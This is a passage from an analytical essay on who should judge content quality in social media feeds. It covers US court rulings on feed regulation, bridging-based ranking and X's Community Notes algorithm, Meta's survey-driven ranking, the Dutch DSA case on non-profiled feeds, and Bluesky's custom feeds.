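A sceptic can accept every criticism of engagement and still object to holding platforms accountable for content quality. Someone would have to decide what counts as a good post, and would gain power over what billions of people read.

Asking users does not remove this power. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can experiment with survey wording until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

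The argument over who should hold this power reached the US Supreme Court. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from acting on their own judgements of political speech. The Texas law barred them from removing, demoting or "de-boosting" posts because of the viewpoint expressed, and the Florida law barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court decided that the platforms' moderation was not speech, while another decided it was protected editorial judgement.

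In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither appeals court had considered everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages, customer reviews on Etsy or rides on Uber. But a majority also explained how the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, applies to a platform's main feed.

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion began with earlier cases. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them, because choosing what to print is part of an editor's speech. In 1995 it ruled that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. A shopping mall, by contrast, had to let people hand out leaflets, since its owner did not claim to be expressing anything.

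Justice Kagan treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage like newspapers and parades. Both companies write rules about which posts they disfavour and build those rules into their ranking, so the feed expresses their judgement even if they exclude very little. Texas wanted a different mix of viewpoints, and Kagan replied that it is not a government's job to decide which balance of private speech is right.

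A law that made platforms rank civil or well-sourced posts higher would probably meet the same objection. But *Moody* protects a platform's right to judge quality, so it doesn't support the view that platforms should leave quality alone, which was closer to the argument Texas made and lost.

In a footnote, Kagan said that the Court's decision did not deal with feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what that means. Instagram's rating for informativeness raises the same question because it comes entirely from a large language model. EFF, a digital rights group, reads *Moody* as protecting any platform's choice of which posts to recommend. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *In NetChoice Cases*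 that ranking by user behaviour is unlikely to count as expression.

California has since legislated in that gap, forbidding platforms to give minors a feed based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent consents. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), three appeals judges declined to block this rule. They reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to be speech the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that one that only responds to behaviour "probably is not expressive". They did not decide whether any real feed is speech, because NetChoice had given details of only a few of its members' systems. They did block a rule that stopped platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had, because it restricted a particular message and California had less restrictive ways to protect children. NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025)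 objected that the judges had read *Moody* too narrowly and had offered no workable test in its place.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sought an injunction themselves, which federal district judge Edward Davila denied on 5 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Davila agreed that moderation can be expressive, since a ban on self-harm posts involves a moral judgement. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that the person will watch them, whether or not its executives have an opinion about cats. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, attacked the ruling for protecting a platform when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. By October the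 dispute was back at the Ninth Circuit, where California's attorney general was defending the law (MediaPost, 2026, *California To Court*).

Florida's law is also still in court. In June 2026 a judge called it "literally impossible" to obey but sent the case to trial. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court's decision for that outcome.

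Davila's mirror metaphor describes the predictions inside a ranking system fairly well but the weights poorly. Facebook's staff, not its users' behaviour, determined that a long comment would count as 30 likes, partly because the staff thought comments were more meaningful. Iyer told Hendrix more generally that "not making a choice is still a choice", and that political and health posts do not naturally have to compete for engagement.

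Companies that say a feed merely gives people what they want strengthen the case that it only reflects users' behaviour and that a state may therefore regulate it. They gain constitutional protection if they say the feed expresses their own judgement, but then they can no longer claim that quality is not for them to judge. American lawmakers may be able to restrict ranking based on users' behaviour, at least for children, but they will struggle to tell a platform which posts are better. Each quality standard that a company adds to its feed also makes the feed harder for them to regulate.

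## The view that ranking should reward approval across divides

If neither governments nor companies should decide which posts are good, users could decide together, though a simple vote would favour whichever side has more people. Bridging-based ranking is meant to avoid this by rewarding posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other, so the platform has to work out who disagrees with whom. X already does this in Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate the corrections. X publishes the programme's code and ratings, so outsiders have been able to study it in detail.

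### What bridging rewards

Aviv Ovadya argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, that a feed provides "a reward structure for society". Politicians and journalists, like the creators in Immorlica and colleagues' model, supply whatever the ranking favours, and engagement-based ranking favours divisive posts. Ovadya thought a chronological feed would not solve the problem, because it rewards whoever posts most.

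Ovadya proposes "bridging", which would reward posts that get positive reactions from a diverse audience, including posts on divisive subjects. Given two articles about immigration, engagement-based ranking would tend to show a user the one that leaves people ranting, while bridging would show the one that helps each side understand the other. The platform would need a model of the divisions among its users, which might have nothing to do with political parties, and a way to measure whether those divisions were shrinking.

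Ranking by approval across divides favours posts that people on both sides like. In Ovadya's illustration, a green party user sees a blue party member's post at the top of the feed because it is the only post that members of both parties liked. This is different from filling people's feeds with posts by their opponents, and Ovadya cites evidence that such exposure can make polarisation worse.

*Bridging Systems* (2023), which Ovadya wrote with Luke Thorburn, extends the idea beyond social media to human-facilitated group discussions and software that collects opinions from many people. One such tool, Polis, has helped policymakers in Taiwan find views shared by people on opposite sides. Ovadya and Thorburn want to increase understanding and trust so that people can disagree productively. That goal is more demanding than approval, since two sides can like the same post without trusting each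 other more.

Suppose side A has twice as many users as side B. 90% of side A and 10% of side B approve of a partisan post, while 60% of each side approve of a common-ground post.

| Way of counting | Partisan post | Common-ground post |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among all users | 63% | 60% |
| Average of the two sides | 50% | 60% |
| Approval on the less keen side | 10% | 60% |

The partisan post wins a simple vote but loses if the two sides' approval rates are averaged. A high average does not guarantee that both sides approve, however. A post that pleased everyone on side A and 30% of side B would average 65% and beat the common-ground post. Ranking posts by their approval rate on the less favorable side would prevent that, but it would give each side something close to a veto.

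Ovadya thinks platforms might adopt bridging out of self-interest. It could improve their reputation with advertisers, ease pressure from regulators and reduce the cost of moderation, for which Meta was paying one contractor more than $500 million a year. He also thinks engagement might fall at first and recover later, though he concedes that short-term targets may discourage platforms from adopting bridging.

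### How Community Notes finds the divide

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Raters mark each proposed note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Nobody tells the software anything about the raters' politics. It infers who tends to agree with whom by fitting one formula to all the ratings at once:

Predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

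- **The overall mean** reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- **The rater intercept** is how much more or less generous this rater is than others.
- **The note intercept** is how helpful people find the note after the formula has allowed for everything else. X uses it as the note's score.
- **The two factors** place the rater and the note on a single line, with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.

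Film recommenders use the same technique, called matrix factorisation, to find films that match a viewer's taste. Community Notes uses it to separate out the effect of raters' positions, so the note intercept represents the approval that those positions do not explain.

The formula can reproduce the average across sides in the example above if we treat the two posts as notes, place side A's raters at +1 and side B's at −1, and ignore the overall mean and the rater intercepts. The partisan note then gets an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.4, because 0.5 + 0.4 gives side A's 90% and 0.5 − 0.4 gives side B's 10%. The common-ground note gets an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of zero. Side A having more raters does not change these values.

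Often, though, only one side has rated a note. If 20 raters from side A all call a note helpful and nobody from side B has seen it, the ratings alone cannot show whether the note is good or merely pleases side A. The software handles this by regularisation, which adds a penalty for every number in the formula that differs from zero. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor, so the software attributes approval to the factors where it can.

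Suppose the formula would predict a rating of 0.5 from each of these raters before taking the note into account. The note's factor and intercept must then supply the other 0.5. With the raters' positions fixed, the total penalty is smallest when the factor is about 0.42 and the intercept is about 0.08. If both penalties were the same, the intercept would be 0.25. X shows a note only if its intercept reaches 0.40, so this one stays hidden. Now suppose that ten of the 20 raters come from side B and all 20 still approve. A positive factor would lower the prediction for side B, so it can no longer account for approval from both sides. The intercept rises to almost 0.50, and X shows the note.

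Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), who refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, report in *Two Fault Lines* that these penalties are the ones in X's published code. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same values, along with the thresholds for labeling notes. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or less gets the label "Not Helpful", and one between −0.08 and 0.40 gets "Needs More Ratings".

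X has added many other checks. A note's factor must lie within 0.5 of zero, which stops some notes that score well despite dividing raters. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the programme's documentation, describes separate versions of the model for particular topics and for countries where the programme is new, as well as a higher bar for notes that surprisingly many raters mark "Incorrect". X holds every note for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings, and for up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note would soon lose its "Helpful" status.

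Even with these complications, outsiders can check the result. *Request a Note* (2025) describes a rerun of the algorithm that matched X's own decisions on 99.7% of notes. But X could withdraw this access at any time. It keeps only the newest data online, and the file has shrunk. After filtering the file of 14 June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos had 212.9 million ratings to fit, but the same filtering left only 55.7 million in the file of 5 July.

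### Reading the text or predicting each side's reaction

Community Notes cannot score a note until people have rated it. A platform that wanted to score posts immediately could train a classifier to recognise bridging language, such as an admission that the other side has a point. The classifier would need no ratings and no model of who disagrees with whom. But Ovadya warns that software often handles local languages worst in the places where feeds do most harm, and that audio and video are harder to analyse. Writers could also learn the approved tone, much as publishers learned Facebook's weights. Such a classifier also comes close to measuring civility, so it would probably mark down the lead test video for using the word "vermin", even if parents from both parties were grateful for the warning.

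Another design predicts how each side will react. Ranking models already estimate the chance that a given user will like a post, so a platform could average those estimates within each side and combine the two averages. This works in any language and before anyone has seen the post. Ovadya believes Facebook has tried something similar with comments, ranking them higher if people from a diverse audience react well.

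The predictions are less reliable when engagement-based ranking has rarely shown side A's posts to side B, because the model has little evidence of what side B would think of them. The platform also has to choose actions that actually signal approval, since people often share a post to mock it. Community Notes avoids this problem by asking raters directly whether a note is helpful.

### How well Community Notes works

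The notes the algorithm selects seem better than the rest. *Birdwatch*, the paper that introduced the algorithm, describes a survey experiment that showed people notes at random. Those the algorithm had picked did better on key measures than the average note or the notes a simpler crowd vote would have chosen. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite research showing that people reshare a post less once it carries a note.

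That benefit depends on the note arriving in time. In data from September 2025 to March 2026, the typical human-written note that received a verdict took 6.3 hours to get one, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). A false post that spreads in the first hour or two has done most of its damage by then. X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after complaints about slowness, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions.

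Most notes never appear at all. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85% of the notes with at least five ratings. The rate varied widely by subject:

| Subject of the note | Share that X published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

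A shortage of raters explains only part of the problem. The R Street Institute blames the shortage on the grounds that 68.5% of human-written notes that reached a final verdict were successful. But that rate overstates success because it leaves out notes labeled "Needs More Ratings", including some that hundreds of people have rated and disagreed about. Even among notes with 100 to 499 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published only 17.7%.

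The gap matters most around elections. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, examined false election claims on X before the November 2026 midterms and found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Thirteen of the posts carried a note.

X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI accounts write them, while people still rate them. Over the seven months the R Street Institute studied, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes. X published 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Raters submitted about 300 ratings for each AI note published and about 900 for each human note published. They praised the AI notes for being direct and neutral, and their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary.

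The share has since grown quickly. Indicator, which runs the *AI Community Notes tracker*, reported that eight bots were writing half of X's notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), Renée DiResta describes building her own note-writing bot and discovering that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate. This weakens one of the programme's main attractions, that the corrections did not come from the company. Raters still decide which notes appear, but X now has a large say in which notes they judge.

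Other platforms have copied the idea. TikTok has a version called Footnotes, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own notes. Meta (2025) initially built its system on X's code. It requires every note to include a link. Notes do not reduce a post's reach, so on Facebook they inform readers without affecting the ranking.

The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under Meta's system. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Alexios Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes published in the month before the vote. Meta told him that it publishes about 240 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which is very few for platforms of that size. About a quarter of the notes concerned American politics. Some corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta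 had not let professional fact-checkers flag, but many offered unnecessary context or opinion.

Meta is also much less open than X. It told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, but by November it offered only a page linking to about 40 recent notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) expressed "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because so few appear and they take so long. It advised against introducing them in countries in crisis or with a history of organised disinformation. Meta's reply, *Community Notes PAO*, agreed to carry out part of the advice on weighing such risks. Meta has since expanded the programme to Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America.

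### Agreement and accuracy

People on both sides can agree on something false, though so far this seems to be a modest problem for Community Notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, cites early research which found that notes rated "Helpful" tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. Ovadya cites a study in which the combined ratings of enough Birdwatch users came fairly close to the judgements of professional fact-checkers.

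The opposite error, in which an accurate note fails for lack of agreement, looks much more common. During the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its vote counts, and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud. Elon Musk helped to spread the claim, which the Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed. Humans and bots proposed notes, but DiResta reports that none passed.

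Missing notes can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. If readers come to expect notes on false posts, they may assume that a viral falsehood without one has passed a check.

Defenders can reply that no other kind of fact-check would have persuaded the people who believed the Los Angeles story. DiResta, who has supported the programme since 2022, thinks people who distrust institutions can see crowdsourced notes as more legitimate than professional fact-checks. That is a good reason to use bridging for a label presented as the view of both sides, but a poor reason to make it the only defence against false claims about voting, where one side may have a strong interest in the falsehood.

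### Which divides count

The Community Notes model places every rater on a single scale. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it with more scales, the second improved predictions of unseen ratings by about a quarter as much as the first had, and a third added almost nothing. The researchers interpret the first scale as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. These labels rest on their judgment of which subjects fall where, but the statistical evidence for a second divide is strong.

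This second divide helps predict which notes fail. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. For example, a note about vaccines that people on both the left and the right find helpful may still fail because people who distrust health agencies reject it.

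Adding a second line to the model would still leave such notes with low intercepts, so X would also have to change its rule to publish them. It would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both divides. Accepting agreement across either one would let more through, including some that one group strongly rejects. A platform that uses bridging doesn't have to rule on what is true, but someone still has to decide which disagreements matter.

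That decision matters especially to minorities. The Oversight Board warns that in societies divided by ethnicity, religion, language and caste, an algorithm that measures only one divide may miss the one that drives violence. Two large parties that disagree about taxes might both approve of a misleading note about a small religious group, and the algorithm would count their agreement as approval across a divide.

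A minority can lose out even if it is one of the two sides that the model recognises. The worked example put the sides at equal distances from zero, but the penalty on rater factors is lowest when the average rater is at zero, which pulls the larger side towards the middle. If side A were at +0.67 and side B at −1.33, the partisan note's intercept would be 0.63, exactly its approval in a simple vote, and it would again score higher than the common-ground note. The penalty on note intercepts counteracts this pull, because moving zero towards side A would raise the scores of side A's notes and lower those of side B's. The formula therefore does not guarantee equal weight for both sides, so this should be checked in the data.

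Small language communities face a simpler problem, which is a shortage of raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, below the overall rate, and a typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for a typical note overall. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate. Recruiting more raters would probably help these communities more than changing the formula.

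### Raters who work together

Meta argues that its system is hard to game because a crowd of like-minded people cannot publish a note by themselves. It also admits raters at random from a waiting list and requires accounts to be at least six months old. These defences are better at stopping a group from publishing a bad note than at stopping it from blocking a good one, because a note needs support from both sides to appear and opposition from one side can block it.

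According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an account on X called Shadow of Ezra spread a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the story gained "Helpful" status after about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note down, and the note lost that status within about a day. Journalism researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, because notes also lose their status for ordinary reasons.

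According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, X's defences include software that looks for groups of people who keep rating the same notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that X's model, after allowing for ideology, gives careful and careless raters equal influence. They propose that it also estimate each rater's quality. Measuring quality by agreement with the majority would punish honest dissent, so *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes giving more weight to raters who are consistent.

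### From notes to feeds

A feed that rewarded broad approval might fill up with posts that nobody could object to. The table of subjects gives some support to this concern, since notes about scams pass four times as often as notes about immigration. A cat video that 90% of each side enjoyed would easily outrank the common-ground post. To avoid this, a platform could compare each post about immigration with other posts about immigration, which would serve Ovadya's aim of rewarding posts that are well received even though their subject is divisive. Or it could make bridging only one term in the score, so that the cat video's rank would also depend on the others.

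Ranking a whole feed would still be much harder than approving notes. A platform has to rank new posts within seconds, while a decision on a note can wait six hours. It also has to score every post that might appear in the feed, whereas Community Notes can leave nine in ten notes unpublished. Note raters volunteer to answer a direct question about a short, sourced text, but most people who like a post are not judging it on the public's behalf. Success with notes is therefore weak evidence that the approach would work for feeds, and researchers have to test that separately by re-ranking people's real feeds.

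Community Notes also offers a small test of Ovadya's claim that people will produce what a ranking rewards. Note writers know that their work will appear only if both sides find it helpful. Yet 71% of notes fall on their author's own side of the political line, where chance would give 50%. Among raters with a clear political position, Andreou and Sirivianos found that only 9.4% had written several notes that were, on average, close to the middle. Several years of rewarding only notes that bridge the divide have therefore not led most volunteers to write them. Politicians and publishers might adapt more readily, because they have far more to gain from attention than anonymous volunteers do.

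## The view that users should decide what counts as good

Bridging-based ranking applies the same test to everyone's feed, even if they don't care what the other side approves of. Some critics would rather let each user set the test for their own feed. A platform could ask users about individual posts and rank by their answers, using stated preferences (what people say they want) instead of behavior. The company would still control both the question and the formula. Letting users choose the ranking themselves, from options that the platform or outside developers provide, would take away some of that control. In the Netherlands, a court had to order Meta to respect users' choice.

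### Turning survey answers into a ranking

No platform can ask every user about every post, so it asks some users about a few posts and predicts the other answers. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, describe how Meta, their employer, did this for recommended videos on a large platform. The process has five steps:

1. **Sample posts.** The survey appears after randomly chosen videos, whether the user watched, liked or skipped them. A survey about liked videos alone would reveal nothing about the ones people scrolled past.
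2. **Ask.** Meta asked how likely people were to "return to [platform] to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.
3. **Correct for who answers.** Meta estimated each user's chance of responding from their age, region, activity and time on the platform, then gave more weight to the kinds of user who rarely respond. If heavy users answered four times as often as light users, each light user's answer would count four times as much. The correction cannot allow for traits that Meta doesn't record, such as patience.
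4. **Predict the other answers.** A model learns to tell "likely" answers from "unlikely" ones. Meta left out neutral answers because they made the model less accurate.
5. **Adjust the score.** If the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall. Anything in between keeps its score.

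Behaviour still has a large role, because the model in step four includes the predicted chances of the usual engagement actions among its inputs. The survey also adjusts the old score rather than replacing it. Suppose the boost is 0.1, the penalty is half the shortfall, and posts A and B start with their earlier scores of 0.20 and 0.45. If A has an 80% chance of a favourable answer, its score rises to 0.30. If B has a 10% chance, its score falls by 0.14 to 0.31, so B still ranks first. Meta can change the boost and the penalty, so the survey could matter much more or much less than in this example.

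The predictions are also rough. Meta set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the demoted videos would deserve demotion, which means roughly two in five would have received a favourable answer.

### A question about coming back

Meta compared its survey question about returning with two others, one about how well a video matched the user's interests and one that asked, "Was this video worth your time?" Without any survey answers, a model correctly predicted whether a user would return the next day 78.0% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the question about interests raised it to 78.2% and "worth your time" left it at 78.0%. The larger gain is less impressive than it sounds, since only the question about returning asked about the outcome being predicted.

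Meta then ran a live test for 14 days, with these results:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper describes these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but at least the figure for sessions per user must be a percentage, because sessions per user is a count.

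Every measure moved the way Meta wanted. The gain in visits was tiny, equal to about one extra visit a year for someone who opens the app ten times a day. The drop in complaints was larger and more certain, which suggests that people saw fewer videos they objected to. It doesn't show that the videos were more accurate, because viewers may rarely report a false video they like. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value to users, and Facebook's feed without quality terms had looked better for longer than that.

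The choice of question also serves the company. A viewer who fixes a dripping tap with the help of a good repair video may not want to see more of them. Another viewer might regret an hour of celebrity gossip and still honestly predict that they will be back for more tomorrow. In the two-selves model, "very likely" could be the reflective self's forecast of what the impulsive self will do. Meta's data support the second worry more than the first. Answers about returning and about "worth your time" had an average correlation of 0.69 for subjects such as learning and DIY, but only 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. However, correlations do not show which way the answers differed.

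A company that chose its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits would drop "worth your time", even though answers to that question come closer to users' later judgement. Outsiders who wanted to hold a platform to its users' judgement would therefore need some say in what it asks, even if surveys had no other flaws as a measure.

### Steering a feed by behaviour

Users can also try to influence their feeds without waiting for a survey. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people said they deliberately changed how long they lingered on a post. Twelve had left a platform, at least for a while, because its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, and his feed filled with AI content. He stopped using the app for a while and saw less AI content when he came back.

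*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to work out how far ahead a user must think for such tactics to be worthwhile. The reflective self decides whether to open a post, the impulsive self decides how long to stay, and the software tries to maximise viewing time. Posts are either tempting or rewarding. Tempting posts hold everyone's attention for longer, but the user in the model gets more out of rewarding ones. Other users prefer tempting posts, and the software cannot at first tell them apart from her. If she opens every tempting post, she looks like one of them. To show that she isn't, she has to refuse one and give up whatever she would have got from it.

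When the fans are numerous enough for the software to show tempting posts by default, refusing is worthwhile only if:

Horizon > value of rewarding post / (value of rewarding post − value of tempting post)

A user's horizon is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, including the current one. If a rewarding post is worth 10 to her and a tempting one 8, she gives up 8 now by refusing the tempting post and gains 2 on each later recommendation. She breaks even after four later recommendations, so refusing is worthwhile only if her horizon is more than 5. With a shorter horizon, she does better by giving in, and the software keeps showing her tempting posts.

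Shirali also considers a button that users can press, with a little effort, to show disinterest. In the last column below, that effort is set at 0.5, and tempting posts are assumed to hold attention twice as long as rewarding ones.

| Value of a tempting post (rewarding post = 10) | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 |
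| 9.9 | 100 | 55.5 |

The button helps because pressing it reveals the user's tastes, so she can still open some tempting posts without appearing to like them. But the formula implies that the button helps less when posts are more gripping, and those are the posts that critics of engagement-based ranking worry about most. If tempting posts held attention ten times as long, the button would shorten the horizon in the second row only from 5 to 4.85.

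Even a user who has to think 100 posts ahead loses only 0.1 on each post. But the model probably understates the difficulty in other ways, because it assumes that the user knows what each kind of post is worth to her and that the software has accurate information about how every type of user behaves. The man with the AI videos had to guess how his absence would affect the software's recommendations. People with common tastes have an easier time, because the software may show them rewarding posts from the start.

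### The option without profiling

Letting users switch off personalised ranking would spare them this guesswork. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone wants). *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes this as roughly a version without personalisation. Article 27 requires platforms to make such options easy to reach, and Article 25 forbids manipulative design.

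Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta under these articles in September 2025. The group complained that Facebook and Instagram made the option hard to find and returned users to the profiled feed whenever they opened the app or moved to another section (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken the law. It held that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices permanent and the switch easy to find, or it would owe €100,000 a day.

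Meta argued that the order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to obey it. An appeals court then suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the election, which was a large part of why the case had been urgent, took place under the old design. Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users would not get them until mid-March.

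Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would pursue them in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order on 10 March and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At the daily rate, Meta would now reach the maximum after 100 days instead of 50. The judges thought the old maximum gave a company with Meta's finances too little reason to comply, but rejected the €100 million Bits of Freedom had proposed.

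Checking compliance took months, even for something as simple as a switch. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes how the group tested the apps repeatedly with help from users and experts. Meta was releasing the changes in stages and showing different designs to different people, so the testers often could not tell whether they were seeing a violation, an experiment or a bug. By August they had concluded that Meta seemed to be following all the orders, but they still questioned whether it had done so on time.

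The ruling protects only users in the Netherlands, and Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri writes that a win for Meta could restore the version used in the rest of the EU. In March 2026, EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, filed a similar complaint against YouTube, arguing that the platform's option without profiling is counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

The Dutch case is a rare example of accountability with all three parts in place: a legal standard, outsiders who checked compliance and a daily penalty. But the standard covers only the switch, not the posts, so Meta could obey the order while a user's followed accounts filled the feed with clickbait. Bits of Freedom had also complained that the feed without profiling lacked essential functions, but the courts did not rule on this because the group had made no claim based on it.

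### How many people change the default

Few Europeans seem to use the option of a feed without profiling. TNW's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls adoption "modest" and notes that the industry takes this as proof that people don't want it. TNW suspects that it shows how well platforms have hidden the switch. The European Commission apparently lacks good figures too, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to such a feed.

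Evidence from X gives TNW's suspicion some support. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, surveyed American users in 2023, when X let people choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab, which was the default, and a chronological "Following" tab. They found that 24% used the chronological tab. That is a lot of people to reject a default, and well above the share of Twitter users who had turned ranking off in earlier years. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, though, because the 2023 figure comes from regular users who had joined a paid study and reported their own settings.

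Far more people say they would like a different default. In May 2024, the campaign group People v. Big Tech published a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, in which 61% favoured ending profiling by default and 9% opposed it. Campaigners commissioned the poll, and it described the alternative in appealing terms, as a feed of content that users themselves decide they want to see. Support for an idea in a poll is also weaker evidence than use of a real feed.

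Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has described test results that challenge the view that platforms should listen to what users say. He said, as reported by Social Media Today, that Instagram had tested a feed of followed accounts several times. Some people were happy with it and many forgot they were using it, but on average users visited less and less often and reported being less satisfied over time. Their friends then received fewer likes and messages and began to use Instagram less too. However, this is a company's summary of its own unpublished tests, and the average across everyone in a test is a poor guide to how people would feel about a feed they had chosen.

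Switching to a chronological feed may also come too late to make much difference. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative political activists, and that people kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's earlier recommendations.

### Feeds that other people build

Users have little choice if they can only accept the platform's ranking or turn it off. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* doubts that a wholly non-personalised feed is much use, and finds that the platforms' other controls do little more than filter out certain words and hashtags. Middleware would give users more choice by letting outside developers supply their own rankings.

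Bluesky, a social network with 41.41 million users at the end of 2025 according to Bluesky (2026), already lets users choose how the posts they see are ranked. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) argues that Bluesky's custom feeds are the first widely used middleware for ranking. A user finds a feed she likes and pins it to the top of the app. Each time she opens the feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's own server, which returns a ranked list of posts. The feed described in *Paper Skygest* (2026), for example, shows academics posts about research papers from the accounts they follow, newest first.

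Bluesky's own app does not let creators build custom feeds, so they usually rely on third-party tools. This has concentrated hosting. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that a single service, Skyfeed, hosted 85.86% of all custom feeds. Only 0.09% were personalised to each reader, partly because such feeds are much harder to build. A popular feed brings its owner new followers, which gave creators a clear reason to build feeds, but few had a way to earn money from them.

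A feed creator who depends on gaining followers has a reason to chase attention, just as platforms do. But users can drop a bad feed and keep their friends, whereas someone who dislikes Instagram's feed and finds the chronological one useless has to leave their friends there to get away from the ranking.

### What user choice leaves unsolved

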